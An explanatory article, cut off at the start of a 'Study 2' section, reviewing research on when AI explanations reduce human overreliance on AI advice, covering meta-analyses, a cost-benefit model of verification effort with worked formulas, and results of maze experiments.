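# Verification cost and when explanations reduce overreliance on AI

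## What is overreliance, and why were explanations expected to reduce it?

People overrely on AI when they accept a wrong answer from it. Researchers mostly study this problem in what they call AI-advised decision making, in which an AI recommends an answer to a particular case, perhaps with an explanation, and a person who can see the same case makes the final decision. Examples include a radiologist reading a scan that software has already marked, and anyone deciding whether to act on a chatbot's reply to their question. For years, the standard proposal for reducing overreliance was to have the AI explain its answers. Explanations failed to reduce overreliance in most experiments but did reduce it in a few, and researchers took some time to get a good idea of why the results differed.

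Overreliance is the share of an AI's wrong answers that a person accepts, and underreliance is the share of its right answers that a person rejects. Suppose a traveller choosing a hotel reads guest reviews with a browser tool that labels each one genuine or fake, and may also highlight the words that counted towards the label. The traveller decides whether to accept each label. Of 20 labels, 14 are right and 6 are wrong. If the traveller accepts 4 of the wrong labels, overreliance is 4 out of 6, or 67%. If the traveller also rejects 2 of the right ones, underreliance is 2 out of 14, or 14%. Neither rate means much alone, because rejecting every answer brings overreliance to zero and accepting every answer does the same for underreliance.

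How well does the traveller do overall? With only two possible labels, overruling a wrong one gives the right one, so the traveller ends up with 12 + 2 = 14 right answers out of 20. The tool would have scored the same with nobody watching it. More generally, write *a* for the AI's accuracy, *o* for overreliance and *u* for underreliance. On a two-option task the final accuracy is

*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*),

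and this exceeds *a* only when (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*) is larger than *au*. In words, the person has to overrule more wrong answers than right ones. That gets harder as the AI improves. With an AI that is right 95% of the time there are 19 right answers to spoil for every wrong one to catch, and even a person who catches every error must reject fewer than about 5% of the right answers to come out ahead. Complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either does alone, requires this and also that the pair beat the unaided person.

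### The hope behind explanations

Explanations of single answers come in several kinds. Feature highlights mark the parts of the input that most influenced the AI's answer, such as particular words in a review. A rationale is a written argument for the answer. Example-based explanations present similar cases and their outcomes. Counterfactual explanations describe a small change to the case that would have led the AI to a different answer. For some problems, the AI can show a solution path, such as a line through a maze from entrance to exit.

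The original hope was that an explanation that made no sense would make people sceptical of the answer and prompt them to look again. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a CT image but highlights something outside the lung, which gives a doctor grounds to distrust the diagnosis. In a related real case, medical experts who inspected a model of pneumonia risk noticed that it treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk of death, and they suspected a spurious correlation. But they were examining the workings of the whole model, which is a different task from spotting a flaw in one answer with limited time and only a few highlighted words to go on.

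Early experiments seemed to support this hope, since people who saw explanations made more accurate decisions. But in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that the AI alone outperformed the human-AI team in every one of these experiments they examined. In one study of fake hotel reviews, accuracy was 51.1% for people alone, 74.6% for people with the AI, and 87.0% for the AI alone. When the AI is that much better than the person, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not it improves their judgement. These experiments therefore could not show whether explanations helped people catch errors or merely made them agree more often.

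### An experiment with an AI no better than the people

Bansal and colleagues designed an experiment to tell the two apart. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average participant, so that people would gain little by following it blindly. Across the studies, 1,626 crowd workers took part. The three tasks were judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each review task had 50 reviews, and the AI was right on 84% of them. On the 20 LSAT questions it scored 65%, against 67% for people in a pilot. After each answer, participants learned whether it was correct. On the review tasks they earned an extra bonus only if their accuracy was above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

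Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, a percentage estimate of how likely the recommendation was to be right. The rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases, which either software or one of the researchers had selected. For the LSAT, it was a short rationale adapted from a test preparation book. The book explained only the correct options, so the researchers wrote supporting arguments for the wrong ones in the same tone and at the same length. LSAT participants who saw explanations therefore read a competent argument for the AI's answer even when it was wrong.

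The pairs achieved complementary performance on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%, while people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%. Adding explanations did not measurably improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews, people who also saw highlights for the AI's chosen answer scored 88%, a difference well within chance. Highlights picked by a human expert did not help either.

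Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy rose a little when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, so the average stayed roughly flat. Bansal and colleagues also tried a version that gave reasons for the runner-up answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but doubting a recommendation only helps if one can then find the right answer, and their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

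The book reviews were a partial exception, because explaining the AI's chosen answer improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5% over showing confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues point out that most of the reviews the AI got wrong were ones most people got right unaided. They suggest that participants who had seen the AI fail on easy reviews learned to rely on it less. This is a guess made after the fact, and they call it one possible explanation. Still, it suggests that an explanation's effect depends on the task and on how easily people can see for themselves that the AI is wrong.

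The comparison group in this experiment saw the AI's confidence along with its answer, which already gave people a hint, case by case, about when to be wary. Many later experiments instead use a prediction-only condition, in which the comparison group sees the AI's answer without any explanation. This experiment therefore found that explanations add nothing on top of confidence, which is harder to improve on than the answer alone.

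Explanations have not done much better on the easier test, even when a modern language model writes them. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict whether someone's income exceeded a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and most also read an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive prose. Accuracy was no higher with any explanation than with the prediction alone. With explanations, people relied more on both correct and incorrect predictions.

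People who see an AI's explanations often accept more of its errors than people who don't. This is puzzling because an explanation gives them extra information, which should at least sometimes look wrong when the AI is wrong.

### What pooled studies add

A single experiment can happen to use unrepresentative tasks, so meta-analyses, which combine many experiments, are useful. They mostly report effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages in units of the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

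The first meta-analysis devoted to explanations, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), covered only nine articles and found no benefit beyond that of showing the AI's prediction. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covered three times as many articles. It compared AI advice with and without explanations across 7,706 participants and found that explanations improved performance slightly. Two further results cast doubt on even that gain. Studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains, and the type of explanation (highlights, examples or counterfactuals) made no significant difference, so if some property makes an explanation useful, these categories do not capture it.

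Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, asked more broadly when people and AI do better together. Across 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. They suggested that researchers de-emphasise explanations and study the division of labour instead.

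Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI. They again found that people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). This time, studies in which the AI gave an explanation had larger gains over people alone (*p* = 0.002). That does not amount to a reversal, because this gain grows whenever people defer more to an AI that is better than they are, as Bansal and colleagues had warned. The analysis also compares different studies, which may differ in much besides the explanation, and Vaccaro and colleagues present it as exploratory.

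Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, recoded the studies from the 2024 meta-analysis. Where people saw explanations but never learned whether their answers were right, human–AI pairs did clearly worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.31). Where people had both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.3), but it was based on 24 effect sizes and its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Perhaps people need feedback to learn to recognize bad explanations. But none of the recoded studies varied feedback within an experiment, and the beer, book and LSAT results suggest that feedback isn't enough to make explanations useful. Those participants got feedback after every answer and beat the AI, but they did just as well without explanations.

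### Is it always a mistake to accept a wrong answer?

So far, accepting a wrong answer has counted as the person's mistake. Fok and Weld think this conflates two ways of judging reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is judged by whether the AI was right in the case at hand, while strategy-graded reliance is judged by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, given the information available at the time.

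In their example, a person has been right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure about a case and sensibly goes with the AI. If this is the one case in 100,000 where the AI is wrong, outcome grading counts the decision as overreliance. Over 100,000 cases, someone who always defers to this AI can expect about one error, against 40,000 for someone working alone, yet has an overreliance rate of 100%.

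Fok and Weld's second objection is that outcome grading depends partly on chance. Two loan applications may be identical and receive the same AI prediction, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. Outcome grading then counts following the AI as correct in one case and as a mistake in the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Good outcome-graded reliance also does not guarantee good decisions. Suppose two people can both tell perfectly when an AI is right, and solve the problem themselves whenever it is not. Their reliance is equally faultless, but if the AI is right 10% of the time and they are right 80% and 50% of the time on their own, their final accuracy will be 82% and 55%.

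A strategy-graded measure needs some basis for the expectation. Track records are the obvious basis, but a person who relies on them alone will always defer to the same party and so can never be more accurate than that party. To do better, people need information about the particular case. For example, experienced photographers generally trust a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it tends to fail. The AI's answer can also be informative if its positive findings are nearly always right and its negative findings are wrong more often. Whether an explanation adds anything further is disputed.

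Despite these objections, most experiments still grade reliance by outcome. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure appropriate reliance and found three ways of defining it, all of which depend on whether the AI's advice was correct. Thirteen of the experiments reported overreliance as a rate. Ten used a newer measure, which records each person's own answer first and then how often those who started out wrong switch to correct advice. This measure still grades by outcome, but it avoids counting people as misled by the AI when they would have made the same mistake unaided.

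Outcome grading is attractive largely because it is practical. Experimenters have the answer key, so they can sort the AI's answers into right and wrong and count acceptances. Strategy grading would require estimating, for each participant and each case, how likely the person was to get it right alone and what the person had reason to believe about the AI. The loan objection to outcome grading does not apply to a maze, where the correct answer is fixed and anyone willing to spend the time can find it. The objection about the excellent AI still applies, because it can be reasonable to accept an answer that one could have checked. A high overreliance rate means that people accepted many of the AI's wrong answers, but whether they were wrong to do so depends on how good the AI was and how much work it would have taken to catch the errors.

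The averages may conceal that work. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 tasks from earlier studies of explained advice. In 21 there was no complementary performance, and in three more it appeared both with and without explanations. Explanations seem to have helped in the remaining five, and Fok and Weld argue that they did so by letting people verify the answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues had earlier attributed overreliance to people not thinking about the explanations, while a later cost-benefit account holds that people check an answer when checking takes little enough effort to be worthwhile. All three accounts need to specify the conditions under which explanations work.

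## When does checking an AI's answer pay?

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) presents a cost-benefit account in which people who accept an AI's wrong answers are often making a reasonable choice about where to put their effort. In this account, an explanation will change that choice only if it makes checking easy enough.

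Someone who receives an AI's answer can accept it, check it, or ignore it and solve the problem alone. Accepting takes almost no effort but lets every error through. Solving takes time and thought, and the person may still get the answer wrong. How much work checking takes depends on the task and on what the AI provides with its answer. People weigh these drawbacks against what they stand to gain from being right, such as money or professional success, and choose the option that seems most worthwhile. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat both checking and solving as ways of engaging with the task, in contrast to relying on the AI. The difference between checking and solving matters here because an explanation mainly changes how much work checking takes.

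People rarely use a suggested auto-reply for an important email to their boss, and they overrule a virtual assistant that has misunderstood them. These cases make sense if people are more careful when a mistake would be embarrassing or is easy to spot. They would be hard to explain if overreliance came from a fixed flaw in human thinking, such as a tendency to anchor on the first answer one sees.

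The account also offers a reason why explanations so often failed in earlier experiments. Reading an AI's argument about a reading comprehension question takes about as much effort as answering the question. In another experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its estimate by listing the ingredients. To check the list, one had to guess the calories in each ingredient and add them up, which is no easier than guessing the total. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that researchers had mostly studied tasks like these, where checking the explanation and doing the task cost about the same. They made five predictions about what would happen elsewhere:

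1. The harder the task, the more an explanation reduces overreliance compared with the AI's answer alone.
2. The easier an explanation is to understand, the lower overreliance will be.
3. The more money people earn for a right answer, the lower overreliance will be.
4. The harder the task, the more people will value an explanation.
5. The easier an explanation is to understand, the more people will value the AI that gives it.

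In the last two predictions, "value" means how much pay people will give up to have the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested all five predictions on people solving mazes with a simulated AI.

*When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop version of the work, had a single hypothesis, that making a task harder reduces overreliance when people have explanations. The later wording is more careful because a harder task also gives people more reason to accept whatever the AI tells them, so overreliance may rise with difficulty even while explanations do more to reduce it. The workshop paper also described the choice between strategies as unconscious. The claim is that people's behaviour shifts as if they had weighed the costs, even though they don't consciously calculate them before deciding whether to read an explanation. This idea is much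 older than research on AI explanations.

### Where the account comes from

In the 1950s, Herbert Simon argued that people usually look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. Later researchers described this as a trade-off between effort and accuracy. Someone looking for a flat could score every flat on every feature, or take the cheapest one within walking distance of work. The first method will probably find a better flat, but the second may be the better method because it takes less effort.

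This reasoning assumes that people find mental effort unpleasant in itself. Psychologists had good evidence that people and animals avoid physical work when the reward is the same, but they had mostly just assumed the same of mental work. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) tested this directly in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*. In their first experiment, 43 people repeatedly drew a numbered card from either of two decks. Depending on the card's colour, they judged either whether the number was even or whether it was less than five. In one deck the colour usually stayed the same from one card to the next, and in the other it usually changed, so people had to keep switching judgements. Participants weren't told about this difference, but 36 of them drew more often from the easier deck, and the average across all participants was 68% of draws.

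Participants preferred the easier deck even though they believed the session would last an hour regardless, so they were not just trying to finish early. The 14 people who made more errors on that deck still chose it 80% of the time, so they weren't just avoiding mistakes either. Twelve people said they had never noticed any difference between the decks, even after hearing what it was, but they chose the easier one 71% of the time. So people can avoid mental work without knowing they are doing it.

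People also trade mental work against pay, based on how much an extra minute of hard thinking would earn. In *A Labor/Leisure Tradeoff in Cognitive Control* (Kool and Botvinick, 2014), participants watched a stream of faces for 40 minutes and switched as they liked between two tasks. The easy task earned nothing and only required them to press a button when they saw a child. The hard task earned sweets for every face, but they had to press whenever a face matched the one three steps earlier. A week or two later, the same people returned to half the rate of pay, plus enough free sweets at the start that anyone who worked as long as before would end up with the same total. On average, they spent 29% more time on the easy task and got 6% fewer sweets.

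Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured how much money people would give up to avoid mental effort. They offered people a choice between a harder task for more money and an easier one for less, and adjusted the amounts until people found the two equally attractive. People gave up substantial rewards, and gave up more as the harder task demanded more of their memory. Vasconcelos and colleagues used this method to measure how much people value explanations.

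Research on decision support systems, which are programs that help people compare options, applied ideas about mental effort to software design. Todd and Benbasat (1999), in *Evaluating the Impact of DSS, Cognitive Effort, and Incentives on Strategy Selection*, explained how such programs influence decisions by looking at the effort each strategy requires. If a program makes a careful method as easy as a crude one, people should start using the careful method without being told why it is better. Vasconcelos and colleagues adapted their central principle from this work. In these terms, an explanation is a decision aid for checking an AI's answer.

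### A rule for accepting

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, turned part of this reasoning into a formula. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem alone. A right final answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and solving costs λ in time and effort. P_AI is the probability that the AI is right and P_H is the probability that the person will be right if they solve the problem. Accepting is then worth P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)β on average, and solving is worth P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)β − λ. Comparing the two gives a simple rule, which is to accept whenever

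P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

The stakes, γ + β, are the difference between being right and being wrong. If solving the task took no effort, the person would accept the AI's answer only when the AI was at least as accurate as they were. Effort lowers the accuracy they require, especially when the stakes are small.

Suppose a worker earns 10 pence for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so the stakes are 10. Working alone, the worker is right 90% of the time, but would pay 4 pence to avoid the effort. The AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting its answer is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 pence on average, while solving the problem alone is worth 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5 pence. By the rule, the worker should accept the AI's answer unless its accuracy falls below 0.9 − 4/10, or 50%.

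Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance, because the worker would have been right more often alone. The problem arises even when they assume that the worker trusts the AI, knows exactly how likely it is to be right, and reasons perfectly. The worker has no reason to act differently, but an employer who cares about accuracy and does not feel the worker's effort will see a problem. Holstein and colleagues propose to align the two interests with bonuses for solving problems independently.

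### Adding the option to check

Their model does not include the option to check, so it cannot show what effect an explanation would have. Vasconcelos and colleagues include checking but give no formula for when it is worthwhile. A simple extension, which appears in neither paper, provides one.

Suppose the worker can pay a cost *c* to find out for certain whether the AI's answer is right. If it is right they accept it, and if it is wrong they solve the problem themselves. In 80% of cases the check confirms the answer and the worker has spent *c* for nothing. In the other 20% it replaces a wrong answer, worth nothing, with a solution worth 5 pence after effort. Checking every answer therefore adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 penny per problem, and the worker should do it only if each check costs less than that. In general, checking beats accepting when

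*c* < (1 − P_AI)[P_H(γ + β) − λ].

The first factor is how often the AI's answers contain an error. The term in brackets is the benefit of finding an error, minus the effort of fixing it.

With no explanation, the only way to check may be to solve the problem and compare answers. That would cost about 4 pence, so the worker accepts everything. An explanation that halves the cost to 2 pence changes nothing, but one that cuts it to 0.5 pence makes checking worthwhile. Overreliance then drops from 100% to zero, and final accuracy rises from 80% to 98%, because the worker keeps all the AI's right answers and corrects nine in ten of the wrong ones. That is better than either the worker or the AI could do alone. A modest improvement in an explanation can therefore have no effect or a very large one, depending on whether it brings the cost of checking below the limit. In a group of people the change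 would be more gradual, because the same check costs some of them more than others.

The limit moves with the stakes and with the AI's accuracy. At stakes of 50, checking beats accepting at any cost below 8.2. But at those stakes the worker would no longer accept unchecked answers anyway, because solving is now worth 41 pence against 40 for accepting. A check has to beat solving too, which it does when

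*c* < P_AI[(1 − P_H)(γ + β) + λ].

When the AI is right, checking its answer saves the worker the effort of solving the problem and the risk of getting it wrong. In this case, checking is the best choice only if the verification cost is at most 7.2.

A more accurate AI lowers the limit on what a check can cost. If the AI errs 2% of the time and the stakes are back at 10, a check is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.1. The worker therefore no longer reads the explanation that changed their behaviour when the AI erred 20% of the time.

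| Situation | Value of accepting | Value of solving | Choice without a check | Checking is best below a cost of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 8 | 5 | Accept | 1 |
| Stakes of 50 | 40 | 41 | Solve | 7.2 |
| AI wrong 2% of the time | 9.8 | 5 | Accept | 0.1 |
| Solving costs 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 | Solve | 1.2 |
| Solving costs 8 | 8 | 1 | Accept | 0.2 |

Real checks make mistakes. Let *h* be the detection rate, the share of wrong answers that the person rejects after checking, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of right answers that they reject by mistake. The average gain from checking over accepting is then

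(1 − P_AI)*h*[P_H(γ + β) − λ] − P_AI·*f*[(1 − P_H)(γ + β) + λ] − *c*.

The middle term is the money lost to false alarms. Each false alarm makes the worker solve a problem the AI had already got right, and the worker may get it wrong. In the starting example, a check that catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of right answers gains 0.8 pence and loses 0.4 to false alarms. The most it can cost and still be worthwhile falls from 1 penny to 0.4 pence, so the explanation that cost 0.5 pence to check is no longer worth reading.

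In this example, even a check that takes no effort helps only if the worker is more than four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. With the AI that errs 2% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 49. This is a serious problem for explanations that sound equally good whether the answer is right or wrong, like Bansal and colleagues' LSAT rationales. Making an explanation shorter or clearer won't make it worth checking if it doesn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

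### How difficulty changes the result

The first prediction of Vasconcelos and colleagues was that explanations help more as tasks get harder. The formula agrees only up to a point.

When solving costs 0.5 pence, the worker does better by solving (8.5) than by accepting (8). The worker wouldn't accept answers blindly even without an explanation, so adding one can't reduce blind acceptance. A good check could still prevent some of the worker's own mistakes, but an experimenter measuring overreliance would see little change. As solving gets more costly, the worker switches to accepting, and a cheap check can then make a difference. If solving gets more costly still, the value of a check falls again. At a solving cost of 8, a check is worth at most 0.2, because a worker who finds an error must spend 8 pence of effort to get an answer worth 9 on average.

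The value of a check therefore peaks at middling difficulty, where the worker does equally well by accepting the AI's answer or solving the task. In the example, this happens when solving costs 1, and a check is then worth up to 1.6. In general, the peak equals P_AI(1 − P_AI)(γ + β), which is largest when the AI is right half the time, since the worker is then least able to guess whether its answer is correct.

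These figures hold the worker's accuracy at 90%, but people usually make more mistakes as problems get harder, which further lowers the value of finding an error. The limit also depends on which problems the AI gets wrong. In the starting example, it drops from 1 to 0.4 if the AI's errors fall on cases where the worker is right only 60% of the time, and approaches 2 if they fall on cases that are trivial for a person. The book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study were closer to the second situation.

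Repairing a wrong answer can also take little effort. With only two options it takes none, so a perfect check is worth up to 0.2 × 10 = 2 pence however hard the question is to solve from scratch. With four options, someone who has ruled out the AI's answer can guess among the other three and be right a third of the time with no further effort. The limit therefore never falls below about 0.67 pence, and once the effort of solving is equivalent to more than about 5.7 pence, the worker does better to guess. On tasks like this, explanations could keep reducing overreliance at any level of difficulty, as long as they stay easy to check. Accuracy would improve by less, because a worker who rejects a wrong answer and guesses has avoided overreliance but will usually still be wrong.

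The prediction that explanations help most on the hardest tasks assumes that a person who finds an error can then come up with another answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes with four possible exits, so a person who rejected the AI's answer could guess another exit. A lawyer who finds that an AI's draft argument fails has no short list of alternatives to choose from.

### How far people follow the arithmetic

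People decide whether to check an AI's answer based on how much effort checking seems to take and what they believe about the AI, and they may be wrong about both. They often can't know how much effort a check will take until they start it. Someone given a long explanation may skip it even if a glance at the third line would have revealed the error.

Beliefs about the AI's accuracy matter just as much. If the worker in the example thinks the AI is right 98% of the time, when the true figure is 80%, they will skip any check that costs more than 0.1 and miss errors worth finding. Explanations can make this worse. Suppose an explanation lowers the cost of a check to 0.5 but sounds so competent that the worker's estimate of the AI's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. The most the worker would accept as the cost of a check then falls from 1 to 0.5, which is exactly what the check costs, so they have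 no reason to prefer checking to accepting the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave trust out of their account, though they mention a study in which empty explanations raised people's trust in a recommendation system nearly as much as real ones. The omission may matter, because an explanation can make checking easier and also raise trust enough that people see no need to check.

The terms of the formula may not be independent either. The experiments in *A computational account of why more valuable goals seem to require more effortful actions* suggest that people expect a task to take more effort when the reward is larger. If so, raising the reward will also raise the apparent cost of checking, and will change behaviour less than the formula implies. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, also review evidence that people can value an outcome more because they worked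 for it. Some of the maze solvers enjoyed the mazes, so solving them may have had almost no cost for those people.

Some people do not seem to weigh effort against benefit. In *Cost–benefit considerations have limited effect on the decision to exert cognitive effort*, participants wrote computer code that had to repeat an operation several times. They could write the operation out each time or put thought into a reusable function, which saves more work the more repetitions there are. Fewer than half took the number of repetitions into account, and the rest never wrote a function. When the researchers instead asked people to plan the work first, most intended to write functions whenever anything repeated, regardless of how often. People may likewise check AI answers out of habit or because they think they should, in which case making checks easier won't change their behavior much.

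The closest test of the three-way choice comes from research on alarms. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), students played operators at a chemical plant. When an alarm went off, they could act on it, ignore it, or cross-check it against the plant's data. A cross-check always showed whether the alarm was genuine, but it took about eight seconds and kept them from a second task that also earned points. The share of genuine alarms varied between groups, from 10% to 90%.

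Manzey and colleagues expected people to check most when half the alarms were genuine and least at the two extremes, as the formula above also predicts. The results matched this at only one extreme. When 90% of alarms were genuine, people mostly acted on them without checking. When 90% were false, people still checked nearly every one instead of ignoring them, although missing a real problem lost them no more points than reacting to a false alarm. This checking hurt their performance on the second task. In the groups where at least half the alarms were false, people completed about 60 orders, against 75 in an earlier experiment where nobody could check. Perhaps the chemical plant story made a missed alarm feel worse than the points implied. Manzey and colleagues also suggest that people would rather be wrong by following a machine than by ignoring it. With AI advice, that preference would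 make people accept wrong answers even when the penalties favour doubt.

They then made checking harder. Nearly doubling the time a check took, to about 14 seconds, only slightly reduced how often people checked. Giving them a third task to do at the same time reduced it much more. In that experiment, people ignored most alarms when 90% were false, and acted on most of them without checking when 70% were genuine. These comparisons are between separate experiments, and the later ones had only 12 people in each group. But the comparisons suggest that the burden of a check depends heavily on what else the person has to do, not just on how long the check takes. In one study that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, doctors had no time for explanations of predictions about individual patients, and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

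## What did the maze experiments find?

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the cost-benefit account with mazes because they could vary the effort of solving a maze separately from the effort of checking an AI's answer. Participants had to say which of four possible exits a maze's starting point led to. The AI suggested an exit and, for some participants, also showed the path it had supposedly taken. Bigger mazes take more work to solve. The path is easy to check when it is drawn on the maze, and much harder when it is a list of directions.

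The five online studies had 731 participants in total. Easy mazes were 10 × 10 squares, medium ones 25 × 25 and hard ones 50 × 50. Six people tried the mazes beforehand without any help. The researchers kept an easy maze only if all six solved it, and a medium or hard maze only if at least one failed.

Instead of using a real AI, the researchers wrote the suggestions in advance and made exactly 80% of them right, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in a pilot. The path was correct when the suggestion was right, and went through a wall to reach the wrong exit when the suggestion was wrong. In the formula for checking, following the path carefully therefore had a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero, so its cost was the main thing that could vary. This design favored explanations, because a real AI can give a bad argument for a right answer or a convincing one for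 a wrong answer, and neither happened in the mazes.

Participants first practised alone, then with the AI, and found out after each practice maze whether they were right. Practice gave people who saw the paths a chance to learn that a path through a wall meant a wrong answer, a chance that most users of real AI systems don't get. In the main phase, participants got no feedback. The researchers tried to keep trust from affecting the results by giving the AI no name, calling its answers "suggestions" and not telling people how accurate it was.

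A person who ignores the AI and guesses among four exits will match a wrong suggestion 25% of the time, compared with 50% in a task with two options. The overreliance figures therefore include some matches that happened by chance.

Participants earned $4 for about 20 minutes. In the first three studies, a right answer earned nothing extra, so the most profitable strategy was to accept every suggestion and finish early, but many people did not do this. Some enjoyed the mazes, and others may have felt they ought to do the job properly or worried that the researchers would reject careless work. The cost-benefit account can include such benefits, but nobody measured them, so we don't know how large the stakes felt to participants.

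### Study 1: larger and smaller mazes

The first study had 340 participants. Half saw only the AI's suggestion, and half also saw its path highlighted on the maze. Within each half, 85 people worked on easy and medium mazes and 85 worked only on hard ones. The first group did 30 mazes in the main phase, six of them with wrong suggestions. Hard mazes took so long that the researchers halved the number, which makes 15 mazes and three wrong suggestions per person. (The workshop version of the paper gives the number of wrong suggestions as four.)

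On hard mazes, people who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The estimated difference was 1.74, with a 95% credible interval (the range with a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the model and the data) from 0.89 to 2.76. On easy mazes there was no clear difference, as Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted. They had also predicted a reduction on medium mazes but did not find a clear one.

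These estimates are differences in log-odds. The odds of accepting a wrong answer are the probability of accepting it divided by the probability of rejecting it. Someone who accepts two wrong answers for every one they reject has odds of 2 and log-odds of about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A drop of 1.74 in log-odds divides the odds by *e*^1.74, or about 5.7.

An appendix to the workshop paper by Vasconcelos and colleagues gives the coefficients of a second, more conventional analysis of the same data. On hard mazes, the log-odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were 0.686 without an explanation. Highlights lowered them by 1.679, to −0.992. The formula 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*) converts these log-odds to probabilities of 67% and 27%. The table gives the same conversion for each maze size, next to the differences and intervals from the main analysis.

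| Maze | Overreliance, suggestion only | Overreliance with highlights | Difference in log-odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium | 20% | 9% | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard | 67% | 27% | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

The percentages are the model's estimates for a typical person on a typical maze. Averages over everyone's answers would probably be closer to 50%, because some people accept almost everything and some mazes fool almost everybody. The estimates are also rough, since another model in the same appendix, apparently for the medium mazes, gives 3% instead of 9% for overreliance with highlights.

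On easy mazes, almost nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, so highlights had little overreliance to reduce. The cost-benefit account predicts that highlights would make little difference here, but so would any other theory, because there were hardly any errors to prevent. The interval is also too wide to show that the two groups were equal.

The results for the medium mazes were inconclusive. The best estimate is that highlights cut overreliance by about half, but the interval around that estimate just includes zero effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that these mazes were not hard enough for highlights to save much effort.

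The account's first prediction was that explanations reduce overreliance more as tasks get harder. Highlights had a clear effect on hard mazes and an unclear one on medium mazes, which does not show that the two effects differ. The researchers analysed the hard mazes in a separate model and did not compare them directly with the others. Subtracting one estimate from the other gives a difference of 0.8 in log-odds, with an interval of roughly −0.7 to 2.3, so it is quite possible that highlights divided the odds of overreliance by the same factor on both. The results fit the prediction better when measured in percentage points. Highlights removed about 40 points of overreliance on hard mazes and about 10 on medium ones, largely because people accepted many more wrong suggestions on hard mazes to begin with.

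Easy and hard mazes also differed in more than size. In the pilot, people working alone scored 83.5% across all three sizes. They rarely failed on easy mazes, so they must have scored below 83.5% on at least some of the larger ones. The AI was right 80% of the time on every size, so it was worse than people on easy mazes and may have been as good or better on hard ones. Someone who accepted its suggestions on hard mazes saved more effort, but may also have given up less accuracy. Both are reasons to accept under the rule that Holstein and colleagues proposed, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

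The other failed prediction was about Need for Cognition, psychologists' term for how much a person likes mental effort. Participants rated statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". The researchers expected highlights to matter less to people who enjoy thinking hard, since they would check the answers anyway. On hard mazes they found no clear sign of this (0.35, interval −0.76 to 1.49). They found the expected pattern on medium mazes, but only in an unplanned analysis. One possible reason for the difference is that a hard maze, at 50 × 50, is too much work even for people who like puzzles.

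In another unplanned analysis, highlights improved final accuracy on hard mazes. Bansal and colleagues had looked for a similar gain from explanations and found none. Fok and Weld credit explanations with complementary performance on five tasks, including maze solving. Based on the overreliance estimates, people would have scored about 95% with highlights and 87% without, against 80% for the AI, if they had accepted every right suggestion and found the correct exit whenever they rejected a wrong one. These are upper limits, because people who reject an answer on a hard maze often pick another wrong exit. The comparison with unaided people is less firm, because participants solved only a couple of hard mazes alone, as practice.

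### Study 2: the same path in words

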